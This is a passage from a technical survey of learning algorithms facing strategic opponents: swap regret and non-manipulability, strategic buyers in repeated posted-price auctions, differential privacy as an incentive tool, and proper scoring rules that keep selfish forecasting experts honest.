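This also explains why a learner with only two actions is safe. Apart from leaving every choice unchanged, a replacement rule for actions A and B can only change every choice to A, change every choice to B, or swap the two. The gain from swapping them is the sum of the gains from the other two rules. A learner with no regret relative to always playing A or always playing B therefore has no swap regret.

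A construction by Blum and Mansour turns a no-regret algorithm into a no-swap-regret one. It runs a separate copy of the algorithm for each action, which learns what to play in place of that action. Suppose the copy for A keeps A with probability 80% and switches to B with probability 20%, while the copy for B switches to A with probability 40%. The learner then plays the probabilities that these switches leave unchanged, which are two thirds for A and one third for B. Each copy receives feedback scaled by the probability of its action, so it accounts for only that share of the learner's play.

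The protection slows learning. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2022) bounds total swap regret for this construction at order $\sqrt{TN\log N}$ with $N$ actions, compared with $\sqrt{T \log N}$ for ordinary regret. By those bounds, a learner with 100 actions needs about 100 times as many rounds to bring its average swap regret as low as its average regret. Hartline adds that in some games the optimizer's payoff falls to $V$ very slowly even as swap regret vanishes. An optimizer that expects to play only a few thousand rounds might still profit.

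### When a learner is non-manipulable

A learning rule is *non-manipulable* if an optimizer gains nothing in the long run by varying its play over time. No-swap-regret learners have this property, and Mansour and colleagues proved that a learner needs low swap regret to cap every optimizer's payoff at $V$. For any learner that can suffer total swap regret $R$ on some sequence of feedback, they construct a game in which an optimizer earns at least $R/2$ more in total than it would by earning $V$ per round.

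The construction uses the replacement rule that would have helped the learner most on that sequence. It sets the optimizer's payoff in each round to half of what the learner would have gained by following that rule, so the optimizer profits only from the learner's mistakes. A learner that responds optimally to a fixed policy has nothing to gain from replacing its action, so $V$ is at most 0. But an optimizer that reproduces the bad sequence earns $R/2$.

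So for two players who each choose from a list of actions, a no-regret learner is non-manipulable exactly when it has no swap regret. The no-regret condition matters because a learner that always plays the same action also gives the optimizer no reason to vary its behavior, but it learns nothing. The equivalence covers every payoff the optimizer might have, so a developer who knows an opponent's interests may find that a learner with some swap regret is safe against that opponent.

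A non-manipulable learner can still do badly. In the restaurant game, for example, $V$ is 1.5 for the restaurant, but the platform gets nothing from recommending it.

### Learners that see the situation before acting

Many learners choose a plan rather than a single action. A chatbot that recommends one of three products to each of ten types of customer has $3^{10}$, or 59,049, possible plans. Treating each plan as a separate action would make swap regret far too slow to reduce. Running a separate no-swap-regret learner for each type is faster, but Mansour and colleagues found simple games in which an optimizer can still exploit the combination. Each learner may respond well to a different average of the optimizer's behavior, whereas an optimizer with a fixed policy has to use the same policy for every type.

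Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, solved this with a measure they call *profile swap regret*. It starts from the average record of play, which shows how often each pair of moves by the two sides occurred. It then splits that record into hypothetical blocks. In block $k$, which has weight $\lambda_k$, the learner follows a fixed plan $x_k$ and the optimizer a fixed policy $y_k$. If $u_L$ is the learner's payoff, profile swap regret over $T$ rounds is

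$$T \cdot \min \sum_k \lambda_k \Bigl(\max_{x} u_L(x, y_k) - u_L(x_k, y_k)\Bigr),$$

where the minimum is over all ways of splitting the record. If the result is zero, the whole history has the same averages as a series of blocks in which the learner responded perfectly to a fixed policy. The optimizer cannot earn more than $V$ in any such block, so it cannot earn more than $V$ overall.

The converse also holds, so in these games a learner limits every optimizer to $V$ exactly when its profile swap regret per round goes to zero. Computing the profile swap regret of a given history is NP-hard, but Arunachaleswaran and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that keeps it to order $\sqrt{T}$. The algorithm steers the average record towards the set of records with zero profile swap regret, without ever measuring its exact distance from that set. *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based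 Approachability* (2026) develops this approach further and notes that full swap regret, which compares the learner with every possible replacement of its plans, remains intractable.

The guarantee requires a learner that can observe what the optimizer did. Many feedback systems see at most the payoffs their own plans would have earned. A learner with only that information must keep a stricter measure, called polytope swap regret, low. Mansour and colleagues conjecture that the effort this takes must grow exponentially with the number of customer types.

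### When the learner gains from being manipulable

A learner can benefit from being manipulable, so minimising swap regret is not always its best choice. Suppose that, in the three-action game, the learner receives an extra 1 whenever the optimizer plays Bottom, whatever the learner does, and the optimizer earns 0.1 instead of 0 when it plays Top and the learner plays Left. The extra 1 does not affect which action is best for the learner, so the learner's choices stay the same.

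| | Optimizer per round | Learner per round |
|---|---|---|
| No-swap-regret learner | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Learner that follows past totals | 0.95 | 0.5 |

Against a no-swap-regret learner, the optimizer's best policy is to play Top forever, and both sides earn 0.1. Against a learner that follows past totals, the optimizer goes back to its schedule of 500 rounds of each action. The learner still chooses badly in the last 450 rounds, but it collects the bonus 500 times, and both sides end up better off.

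*Contracting with a Learning Agent* (2024), a study of employers and workers, found the same effect in a less artificial setting. An employer who varies the contract over time can sometimes leave both sides better off if the worker learns in the naive, mean-based way, but in many other cases the worker loses.

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2024), in *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games*, ask what a learner should do when it does not know which kind of optimizing opponent it will face. One algorithm *Pareto-dominates* another if it does at least as well against every such opponent and strictly better against some. No algorithm dominates a no-swap-regret learner, but in some games other algorithms dominate multiplicative weights. A learner that uses multiplicative weights in those games earns less against some opponents than it could with a dominating algorithm, and no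 more against the rest.

One of these games uses payoffs from a model of contracts. The learner chooses A, B or C, and the optimizer chooses N or Y. The table shows only the learner's payoffs.

| | N | Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 0 |
| **B** | −1/6 | 1/3 |
| **C** | −1/2 | 1/2 |

The numbers make sense if A, B and C are rising levels of effort and Y means the employer pays a bonus. In the first half of the game, the employer pays two thirds of the time and a mean-based worker plays C, earning 1/6 per round. The employer then stops paying. The worker drops to B and loses 1/6 per round until the end, because average past pay still makes B look worthwhile. Overall the worker earns 0, the same as doing nothing. Replacing B with A would have gained 1/12 per round.

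Even so, no single algorithm is best, and infinitely many are not dominated by any other. The paper suggests starting from a no-swap-regret learner and adding outcomes that would benefit the learner if a particular opponent wanted them too. This would suit a developer with good reason to believe that an opponent's interests partly match its own. A no-swap-regret learner seems safer for a developer facing anonymous sellers.

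### Several learners at once

An optimizer often faces more than one learner. The owner of an online marketplace, for instance, sets rules for many sellers whose algorithms adjust their prices. Having several learners can hurt the optimizer as well as help it. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) shows that an optimizer who faces two no-regret learners may be unable to secure $V$. In one example, the learners each earn 1 if they make matching choices, and the optimizer earns 1 from one match and 0 from the other. If the learners start with the match that gives the optimizer 0, neither has any reason to switch, so the optimizer earns 0 instead of the 1 it would earn in the equilibrium it prefers.

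Protecting each learner separately does not protect them as a group. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with two learners who each try to guess whether the optimizer will play 0 or 1. Each learner earns 1 for a correct guess, and the optimizer earns 1 when the guesses differ. Both learners run Blum and Mansour's no-swap-regret algorithm and draw their guesses independently.

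If the optimizer uses a fixed policy, such as tossing a fair coin, one of the numbers will by chance come up more often than the other. Both learners then lean towards that number, so they agree more than half the time. If the optimizer instead alternates 0, 1, 0, 1, the counts never differ by more than one, so both learners stay close to 50–50 and their guesses differ about half the time. The gain that Collina and colleagues prove is only on the order of 0.00001 per round, but it does not shrink as the game goes on. The optimizer's payoff depends on how the two learners' guesses coincide, which low swap regret does not limit because it only limits what each learner could gain by changing its own guesses.

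If the learners could share secret random numbers, they could act as a single learner and the two-player results would apply. Competing sellers may not trust one another enough for this, and regulators often restrict what competitors may share. Collina and colleagues therefore designed algorithms that work without shared randomness, starting from a first version produced by ChatGPT 5.6. Each round proceeds in four steps:

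1. The learners look up a running tally of the difference between what has happened so far and a series of target outcomes.
2. They imagine an optimizer whose goal is to make that difference larger, and compute a Nash equilibrium of the game among themselves and this imaginary opponent.
3. Each learner plays its own part of the equilibrium, drawing its action independently.
4. They observe what the real optimizer did and update the tally.

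The targets are outcomes in which the optimizer follows a fixed policy and the learners play a Nash equilibrium in response. After $T$ rounds, the average record of play is within $\sqrt{2/T}$ of a mixture of such outcomes, which is 0.01 after 20,000 rounds. A further modification makes all those outcomes available to the optimizer. The optimizer then gains nothing in the long run by varying its play, and each learner also has no swap regret.

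The learners do not need to know the optimizer's objective, but they must know one another's payoffs, which rival sellers may be unwilling to reveal. They must also all follow the agreed procedure. In an extended version, each learner checks whether its payoffs match those expected under the procedure and switches to an ordinary no-swap-regret algorithm if they don't. If another learner defects, this switch preserves the learner's own guarantee but not the group's protection.

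Computing a Nash equilibrium in every round takes a lot of computation, since no efficient method is known for games in general. Collina and colleagues proved that the learners cannot avoid this computation. They have the learners play any two-player game and add an optimizer who sees the learners' current probabilities and can bet on one of them changing its action. The optimizer's payoff is whatever that learner would gain from the change. If the learners are not at an equilibrium, at least one of them would gain by changing its action, so the optimizer can gain by betting on that change. Learners who keep the optimizer's average payoff close to zero must therefore be near an equilibrium in many rounds, so anyone could find an equilibrium of the original game by running the learners' algorithms and watching what they play.

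It follows that no algorithms can be efficient, no-regret and jointly non-manipulable in all games unless randomised algorithms can efficiently solve every problem in a class called PPAD. Finding a Nash equilibrium is among the hardest of these problems, and most complexity theorists doubt that an efficient method exists. The result concerns games of arbitrary size, but a computer can quickly solve a small game, such as one between two sellers with five prices each. Several learners can also be protected efficiently in single-item auctions, because the rules are simple and everybody knows that the seller wants revenue.

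## Lying now to gain later

In the three-action game, the optimizer gave up nothing while it prepared the learner to make mistakes. Often, though, a participant sends a false signal that loses money now, hoping to gain more from what the learner does later. Whether the lie is worthwhile depends on how much the participant cares about the future. Forecasters who want a learner to trust them later face the same choice, but researchers have studied it most closely for a single buyer who keeps returning to a seller that is learning what to charge.

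*Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) uses the example of website owners who sell advertising space through automated auctions. Many of these auctions attract only one bidder, so the owner's minimum price is effectively the price of the slot. The same advertiser may want thousands of slots a day. The owner can learn from each purchase, but the advertiser can refuse a price it would otherwise accept in order to bring later prices down. The paper cites evidence that advertisers in search auctions do behave strategically, at the sellers' expense.

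### What a refusal costs and what it earns

Suppose each item is worth 0.8 to the buyer and the seller asks 0.6. If the buyer lies by refusing, he gives up a gain of 0.2. If the seller then permanently drops the price to 0.3, the buyer gains 0.5 in every later round, which is 0.3 more than he would have gained at the original price.

The buyer counts a gain in the next round at only $\gamma$ times its size, a gain in the round after that at $\gamma^2$, and so on. A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 can reflect impatience, since an advertiser promoting a film has little use for space long after the release. It can also reflect the chance that the buyer won't return. The profit from the refusal is

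$$\Pi = 0.3\,(\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) - 0.2 = \frac{0.3\,\gamma}{1-\gamma} - 0.2,$$

which is positive when $\gamma$ is above 0.4. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the refusal costs 0.2 and earns 2.7.

As with inflated ratings, ordinary regret does not reveal the loss. If the buyer refuses every price above 0.05, a no-regret seller learns to charge 0.05 in nearly all rounds. Amin and colleagues therefore compare the seller's revenue with what it could have earned from an honest buyer. For a buyer with a fixed value $v$, the *strategic regret* over $T$ rounds is

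$$Tv - \sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t\,p_t,$$

where $p_t$ is the price in round $t$, and $a_t$ is 1 if the buyer accepts it and 0 otherwise. In this example it approaches 0.75 per round.

Fast learners are especially easy to mislead. A seller could look for the buyer's value by binary search, asking 0.5 first and halving the range of possible values after each answer. Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2014) point out in *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* that one lie can defeat this method. If the buyer with a value of 0.8 refuses the first price, the seller never again asks for more than 0.5 and loses at least 0.3 in every round.

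### Why a perfectly patient buyer cannot be priced by learning

Let $T_\gamma = 1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{T-1}$ be the value the buyer places on receiving 1 in each of $T$ rounds. In a long game this is close to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$. Amin and colleagues proved that if values lie between 0 and 1 and the buyer knows the seller's algorithm in advance, every algorithm has a strategic regret of at least $T_\gamma/12$ against some buyer. If the buyer does not discount the future, $T_\gamma = T$, so this regret averages at least $1/12$ per round however long the game lasts.

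The proof reduces the repeated game to a single sale. The seller asks the buyer to state its value and simulates how a buyer with that value would play against the algorithm. The seller then picks one simulated round at random, with probability proportional to the round's discount factor, and carries out the sale or refusal from that round. The buyer has no reason to lie, because the simulation plays the best strategy for whatever value the buyer states. If the algorithm lost little in the repeated game, the seller would also lose little in this single sale.

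No single sale in which buyers do best by stating their true value can collect nearly the full value from every buyer. Suppose the value is either 0.5 or 1, and the seller lets a buyer who states 0.5 have the item with probability $x$. The seller can charge that buyer at most $0.5x$ on average, so it falls short of the full value by at least $0.5(1-x)$. A buyer with a value of 1 could also state 0.5 and gain at least $0.5x$, so the seller must let that buyer gain at least as much from stating 1. At $x = 0.5$ both losses are 0.25, and any other $x$ makes one of them larger. Amin and colleagues use a looser constant for the general case and multiply the loss by $T_\gamma$ to get their bound.

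### Making the lie cost more than it earns

If the buyer discounts the future, the seller can protect itself by reacting slowly. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and, after a refusal, the seller keeps the price at 0.6 for 25 more rounds before cutting it. Refusing still costs the buyer 0.2, but the buyer now values the later gains at only $0.3 \times 0.9^{26}/0.1$, or about 0.194, so it accepts the price.

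Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, turn this into a general method. If payoffs per round are at most 1, everything that happens from $D$ rounds onwards is worth at most $\gamma^D/(1-\gamma)$ to the buyer. A delay of

$$D = T_\gamma \ln(T_\gamma/\varepsilon)$$

rounds, with $T_\gamma$ taken as $1/(1-\gamma)$, therefore makes every lie that costs more than $\varepsilon$ unprofitable. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is about 70 rounds. The seller can then use a binary search that allows for small lies by moving its estimate a little less than each answer suggests. While it waits, it charges a price that it already knows the buyer will accept, so the delay costs little revenue.

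A learner can use the same method outside pricing, for example to classify applicants who alter their details. For some of these algorithms, a seller that doesn't know $\gamma$ can run several copies with delays of 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on, much as Lykouris and colleagues did when the amount of corruption was unknown.

Another remedy is to separate the rounds that test prices from the rounds that use the results. Amin and colleagues designed an algorithm that works in phases, each twice as long as the one before. At the start of each phase, the seller tries every price on a fixed list for a set number of rounds. For the rest of the phase, it charges the price that earned the most in those trials. The buyer has no reason to lie after the trials, because its answers then don't affect later prices. To influence the trials, it has to turn down many good offers before it benefits. The algorithm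 also works when the buyer's value varies randomly from round to round, provided that small price changes have only small effects on how often an honest buyer accepts. Its strategic regret is of order $T^{\alpha} + T_\gamma^{1/\alpha}$, up to logarithmic factors, where the seller can choose any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.5$, this is $\sqrt{T} + T_\gamma^2$.

Separate exploration also helps against buyers who falsify information about themselves to get a lower price immediately. Suppose a seller charges 0.5 times some feature of the customer, such as company size, and that understating the feature by $z$ costs the customer $z^2$. A customer whose true feature is 1 reports 0.75 and pays 0.375 instead of 0.5. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), standard pricing algorithms charge such customers too little however much data they collect, because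 customers change their reports in response to the pricing rule. The survey describes an algorithm that alternates between exploring and charging a corrected price. In the example, the seller would add 0.125 to every price. The customer would still report 0.75 but would pay 0.5, which restores the seller's revenue. With $d$ features, the algorithm's regret is of order $d\sqrt{T}$ if the seller knows how much falsification costs the customer. *SALE* (2026) removes that requirement by comparing the true features that returning buyers reveal during exploration with what the same buyers report later.

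The seller can also limit how much the buyer gains from each refusal. In another algorithm that Amin and colleagues propose, the seller starts at a price of 1, lowers it after each refusal, and keeps it fixed once the buyer accepts. For a million rounds, they recommend cutting the price by about 0.1% each time. An honest buyer with a value of 0.8 refuses 224 times. A strategic buyer with $\gamma = 0.9$ refuses only nine more times, because another cut is then no longer worth waiting for, and pays 0.792 from then on. The seller's strategic regret is about 7,900, or 1% of what it could have earned if it had known the buyer's value.

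Mohri and Muñoz Medina showed that no schedule of falling prices can do much better when $T$ is large. If prices fall slowly, the seller makes no sales for a long time, and if they fall quickly, the seller may settle on a price that is far too low. Even against honest buyers, regret is at least of order $\sqrt{T}$ for some buyer value.

Their alternative is to add penalty rounds. The seller searches quickly but lowers a price only after the buyer has refused it $r$ times in a row. In the example, refusing 0.6 for $r$ rounds costs the buyer $0.2(1-\gamma^r)/(1-\gamma)$, and the lower price afterwards earns an extra $0.3\gamma^r/(1-\gamma)$. The lie is unprofitable once $\gamma^r$ is at most 0.4, which takes nine rounds at $\gamma = 0.9$. This is far fewer than the 25 rounds of delay because each penalty round adds to the cost of the lie and postpones the gain. But the seller sells nothing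 during these rounds, even if the refusal was honest.

Mohri and Muñoz Medina's search needs only about $\log\log T$ different refusals, at most six in a million rounds. To protect the seller against every possible lie, $r$ must exceed nine. With $r = 116$, their formula limits the strategic regret to about 610 for the buyer with a value of 0.8 and $\gamma = 0.9$. The seller needs an upper limit on $\gamma$ to choose $r$ well.

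In all these methods except the one for falsified features, the seller offers a single price that the buyer can only accept or refuse. *The Power of Menus in Dynamic Pricing* (Zuo, 2026) lets the buyer choose between two levels of service. Suppose the seller already knows that the buyer's value is between 0.7 and 0.9, and offers full service for 0.72 or 80% of the service for 0.56. A buyer with a value of 0.85 gains more from full service (0.13 versus 0.12), while a buyer with a value of 0.75 gains more from the reduced service (0.04 versus 0.03). The choice shows whether the value is above or below 0.8, and the seller earns at least 0.56 either way. With a single price of 0.8, the seller would earn nothing if the buyer refused.

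To discourage lies, the seller repeats the same menu for many rounds and permanently stops selling if the buyer changes their choice. This threat seems hard to use in practice, since a buyer might switch by mistake and a seller who needs revenue might not carry it out.

The table shows how strategic regret grows for a buyer with a fixed value, ignoring constants.

| Method | Strategic regret | If $\gamma$ stays fixed |
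|---|---|---|
| Small price cuts | $T_\gamma\sqrt{T}$ | $\sqrt{T}$ |
| Penalty rounds | $T_\gamma \log T \log\log T$ | $\log T \log\log T$ |
| Delayed reactions | $\log T + T_\gamma \log T_\gamma$ | $\log T$ |
| Two-option menus | $T_\gamma$ | constant |

Zuo proved that menus cannot improve on order $T_\gamma$ either. Asking the buyer to state its value at the start doesn't help, because for any rule that makes honest statements worthwhile, there is another that uses only menu choices and earns at least as much.

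### Many participants and privacy noise

A participant also gains less from lying when the learner has many participants. If a thousand buyers face a common price, one refusal hardly changes it. The incentive to lie disappears if the seller bases each buyer's price only on other buyers' answers. This is why older pricing models, in which a new buyer arrives every round, could ignore strategic refusals.

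A learner can limit each participant's influence by adding random noise. Under *differential privacy*, changing one participant's data can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. Computer scientists developed this guarantee to keep personal data confidential, but McSherry and Talwar pointed out in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* that it also limits what anyone can gain by lying, whatever that person wants from the outcome.

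For the earlier buyer, with a value of 0.8 and $\gamma = 0.9$, all future purchases are worth at most $0.8 \times 9 = 7.2$. If $\varepsilon = 0.01$ for the whole sequence of later prices, a refusal can raise the expected value of those purchases by about 1%, or 0.07. Refusing costs 0.2, so the buyer accepts the price.

One way to add the noise is to choose a price at random, with probability proportional to $e^{\varepsilon R/2}$, where $R$ is the revenue the price would bring at the values people report. Suppose there are 1,000 buyers, and one price would earn 400 and another 380. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the seller picks the better price only 2.7 times as often as the other, so it often picks the worse one. With 10,000 buyers and the same proportions, the revenue gap is 200, and the seller picks the better price about 22,000 times as often. One buyer with a value between 0 and 1 still can't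 change either probability by more than about 10%.

This makes the seller's rule approximately strategyproof. Under the usual definition, given in *Differential Privacy in Game Theory and Mechanism Design* (2014), nobody can gain more than a small amount by misreporting, whatever the others report. Roth (2017), in lecture notes also titled *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, describes the seller as trading exact strategyproofness for a better revenue guarantee.

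But participants may still gain a little by lying, and they have little reason to report carefully if their reports hardly matter. *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2010) fixes this by occasionally using a second procedure that leaves liars worse off. The expected loss from lying outweighs the small gain from the noisy procedure, so honesty becomes the best strategy when each participant's value depends only on private information. With $n$ participants, the result falls short of the best possible by an amount of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, or roughly 1% with 10,000 participants.

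Privacy noise does not help a seller with a single buyer, because noise that hides the buyer's answers also keeps the seller from learning from them. Even with many buyers, a buyer's patience matters. If the buyer in the example did not discount future rounds, a million of them could be worth 800,000, and $\varepsilon$ would have to be about 0.00000025 to make a refusal that costs 0.2 unprofitable. The seller would need an enormous number of other buyers to learn anything through that much noise.

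### When participants are as patient as the learner

Nedelec, Calauzènes and colleagues (2021), in *Learning in repeated auctions*, doubt that buyers in online advertising can safely be assumed to be impatient. Most advertisers buy through a few large intermediaries, which deal with the same seller billions of times a day and can plan as far ahead as the seller can. If these intermediaries know how the seller has committed to setting prices, they can bid low now to distort the data it will learn from.

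A seller gains nothing on average by adjusting prices as it learns about a buyer who is exactly as patient as the seller. *Optimal Pricing in Repeated Posted-Price Auctions* (Vanunts and Drutsa, 2018) assumes that the seller knows how likely the buyer is to hold each value and wants the highest expected revenue. The seller's best strategy is then to charge the price that would be optimal in a single sale and never change it. A "big deal", in which the buyer pays for all rounds in advance or gets nothing, can do equally well.

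*Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (Albert, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a buyer values an item at 8, 35 or 96 with equal probability. The seller's best fixed price is 96, which earns an average of 32 per round, although two of the three possible buyers never purchase anything. A refusal gives the seller a reason to try 35. But if there are two rounds and the buyer expects this cut, a buyer with a value of 96 will refuse at first and gain 61 by paying 35 in the second round. To prevent this, the seller has to leave that buyer a gain of at least 61, and so can collect at most 131 from them over the two rounds. Including the 35 collected if the buyer's value is 35, the seller earns an average of at most 55.3 over the two rounds, compared with 64 from keeping the price at 96.

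The result changes when one side is less patient than the other. Vanunts and Drutsa found that if the seller is less patient, the big deal beats a fixed price because all the revenue arrives at once. If the buyer is less patient, the best policy changes prices in response to the buyer's answers, but the seller generally has to compute it numerically. Under some of these policies, the seller charges less than a price the buyer has already accepted, or more than one the buyer has refused.

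Albert and colleagues argue that pricing is an unusual case. At the best fixed price, some buyer is indifferent between buying and refusing, so that buyer loses nothing by lying. In their example, that buyer has a value of 96. If the seller can charge only 22, 40 or 61, it charges 61 first and, after a refusal, picks 22 or 61 at random, with an average price of 35. The buyer must agree to buy before the price is drawn. A buyer with a value of 96 gains 70 by paying 61 twice but only 61 by refusing the first offer, so it answers honestly. The seller averages 26.2 per round, compared with 23.3 from the best fixed policy, but less than the 32 it could earn by charging 96 if that price were allowed.

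They also consider other games in which a leader commits to a policy and an equally patient follower has private information. For example, guards may have to protect targets from an attacker whose priorities they don't know. When the followers' payoffs are random and no single action is always best for the leader, the probability that learning helps approaches one as the number of possible types of follower grows. In their proof, the leader keeps to the best fixed policy until the last round, then changes it only if the follower has behaved like one particular group throughout. Other followers could benefit from the change only in that last round, and to do so they would have to act against their own interests in every earlier round. This shows that a leader can gain something by learning from a perfectly patient follower, but the gain per round from this policy shrinks as the game gets longer,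 because the leader uses what it has learned in only one round.

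## Rewarding forecasters and content providers for accuracy

People who advise a learning algorithm may lie to gain influence over it. Many such algorithms combine forecasts from several advisers, called *experts*, and give more weight to those with better records. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) gives the example of the website FiveThirtyEight, which combined opinion polls into election forecasts and published ratings of the pollsters. A pollster with a low rating could lose business, so pollsters had reason to care about the rating formula as well as the election.

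### Why the grading formula matters

Suppose an expert believes an event has probability 0.7, and the learner grades forecasts by *absolute loss*, the distance between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Reporting 0.7 gives an expected loss of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while reporting 1 gives only 0.30. If the learner squares the distance instead, reporting 0.7 gives the lower expected loss.

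| Report | Expected absolute loss | Expected squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 (honest) | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

For a belief $b$ and a report $p$, the expected absolute loss is $b + p(1-2b)$, which is linear in $p$, so the best report is 0 or 1 unless $b$ is 0.5. The expected squared loss is $b(1-b) + (p-b)^2$, which is lowest at $p = b$.

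A *proper scoring rule* is a formula $S(p, r)$ for grading a report $p$ after an outcome $r$, under which no report has a higher expected score than the true belief:

$$b\,S(b,1) + (1-b)\,S(b,0) \;\ge\; b\,S(p,1) + (1-b)\,S(p,0) \quad \text{for all } p.$$

A scoring rule is strictly proper if forecasters get their highest expected score only by reporting what they believe. One example is the quadratic or Brier score, which is one minus the squared loss. Another is the spherical score, which divides the probability given to the actual outcome by $\sqrt{p^2 + (1-p)^2}$, where $p$ is the reported probability that the event happens. Both rules need an outcome to score against.

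A proper scoring rule makes honesty the best strategy only for experts who care solely about their score. Roughgarden and Schrijvers mention a "wet bias" among television weather forecasters, who may announce a 25% chance of rain when they believe it is 5%, because viewers dislike unexpected rain. Under squared loss, this exaggeration increases the forecaster's loss by $0.2^2 = 0.04$ per forecast on average, while an exaggeration of 0.02 would increase it by only 0.0004. The scoring rule sets the attack cost in the profit condition, and that cost is very low for small lies, even when the forecaster gains from them elsewhere.

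### What selfish experts cost the learner

In the model Roughgarden and Schrijvers study, the learner multiplies an expert's weight after each event by a number that depends on the forecast and the outcome. The standard multiplier is $1 - \eta\,\ell$, where $\ell$ is the expert's loss and $\eta$ sets how fast weights change. Experts want to maximize their expected weight, so the learner is incentive-compatible exactly when the multiplier is a proper scoring rule. This holds even if experts collude to raise their combined weight, because their expected total is the sum of their individual expectations.

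If the learner uses absolute loss instead, it can lose important information about the experts' beliefs. Suppose one expert believes the probability is 0.49 and another believes it is 1. Absolute loss leads the first to report 0 and the second to report 1. With equal weights, the reports average to 0.5, a tie, although the average belief is 0.745.

Suppose a learner must answer yes or no and loses 1 for each mistake. If the experts are honest, the standard method loses at most about twice as much as the best expert in the long run. If they are selfish, it can lose four times as much as the best expert. For example, suppose one expert always reports 0, the other always reports 1, and the learner is wrong every time. After 1,000 events the learner has lost 1,000, and the better expert has been wrong at most 500 times. But each time that expert was wrong, it may have held a belief very close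 to 0.5 and rounded it to 0 or 1 because the formula favoured extreme reports. Measured by those beliefs, the expert lost only about 250.

Roughgarden and Schrijvers showed that weighting experts by the spherical score keeps them honest and limits the learner's loss to $2+\sqrt{2}$, or about 3.4, times the best expert's. They also proved that no strictly proper rule can bring the ratio down to 2. If the learner cares about absolute loss, a rule that keeps experts honest has to give a forecast of 0.5 more credit than the learner would like.

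The Brier score shows how this happens. A confident mistake multiplies an expert's weight by $1-\eta$, a forecast of 0.5 multiplies it by $1-\eta/4$, and a confident success leaves it unchanged. Suppose that over 800 events, half of which occur, expert A always says 0.5, B always says 0, and C always says 1. All three have an absolute loss of 400, but A's weight has fallen as if A had made 200 confident mistakes, and B's as if B had made 400. If A is then confidently wrong for 100 events while B is right, the learner still follows A. In the worst case, the learner has been wrong on all 900 events, so its loss is 2.25 times B's loss of 400.

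The gap does not close with time, and under mild conditions it remains even if the learner tolerates lies and tries to correct for them. Randomising helps. The best randomised method in the paper loses at most 2.62 times as much as the best expert, whereas a randomised learner with honest experts would have no regret in the long run.

These are worst cases. Roughgarden and Schrijvers also simulated ten experts who drifted between well informed and badly informed. After 10,000 events, the learners with proper scoring rules had lost about 2% more than the best expert, while the standard learner had lost 15–20% more. After 200,000 events, the figures were 0.3% and 14%. The choice among proper rules made little difference. In practice, honest forecasts seem to matter more than exactly how the learner weights them.

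### Competing for a share of influence

The impossibility result depends on measuring the learner's performance by absolute loss. With squared loss, the standard multiplier is already a proper scoring rule. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020) argue in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* that this doesn't solve the problem, because experts care about their *share* of the total weight, and doubling everybody's weight would give nobody more influence.

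When experts care about their share of the total weight, squared loss no longer guarantees honest reports. Suppose three experts start with equal weights and $\eta = 0.3$. One believes the event has probability 0.5, and the others report 0. If the event happens, the other two lose weight, so each unit of weight the first expert keeps is a larger share of the total. The first expert therefore gains slightly by reporting more than 0.5, and its best report is about 0.52.

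Freeman and colleagues remove this incentive by borrowing from *wagering mechanisms*, in which people bet on their forecasts against one another. Each expert stakes a fraction $\eta$ of its current share, and the experts with below-average losses win from the others. If $\pi_{i,t}$ is expert $i$'s share in round $t$, $\ell_{i,t}$ its loss and $\bar\ell_t$ the average loss weighted by shares, the new share is

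$$\pi_{i,t+1} = \pi_{i,t}\bigl(1 - \eta(\ell_{i,t} - \bar\ell_t)\bigr).$$

Suppose two experts with equal shares report 0.9 and 0.6, the event happens, and $\eta = 0.1$. Their squared losses are 0.01 and 0.16, with an average of 0.085, so their shares become 0.50375 and 0.49625. The shares still sum to 1, so the learner never has to do the rescaling that rewarded lying. An expert's new share falls linearly with its own loss, so it maximises its expected share by minimising its expected loss, which under any proper rule means reporting honestly.

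The total regret is at most $2\sqrt{T \ln K}$ for $K$ experts and $T$ events, which matches Hartline's bound for exponential weights. No algorithm can achieve a lower order for losses in general, but under squared loss a learner with honest experts can keep total regret to order $\ln K$.

Learning is harder when the learner sees only the forecast of the one expert it consults. As in the bandit problem, it can divide the observed loss by the probability of picking that expert, but one bad forecast from a rarely consulted expert could then push the expert's share below zero. Freeman and colleagues prevent this by consulting experts uniformly at random some of the time, which raises the regret to order $T^{2/3}(K\ln K)^{1/3}$. In *Incentive-compatible Bandits*, Zimmert and Marinov (2024) showed that no tuning of this algorithm can do better than order $T^{2/3}$. They cut the regret to order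 $\sqrt{KT\ln K}$ with a small correction to the estimated losses that keeps the update linear in the loss. For ten experts and a million events, ignoring constants, the regret falls from about 28,000 to 4,800. They also give an algorithm that avoids the division.

Freeman and colleagues tested their methods on a FiveThirtyEight contest in which people forecast American football games. Of the 15,702 participants in the 2018–19 season, 302 made a forecast for all 267 games, and the researchers drew groups of experts from those 302. The wagering rule had almost the same regret as standard multiplicative weights, and Hedge, a version tuned for squared loss, did better than both. Because every algorithm received the same forecasts, the test shows that the wagering rule loses little accuracy, but it doesn't measure how much people would have lied under the other rules.

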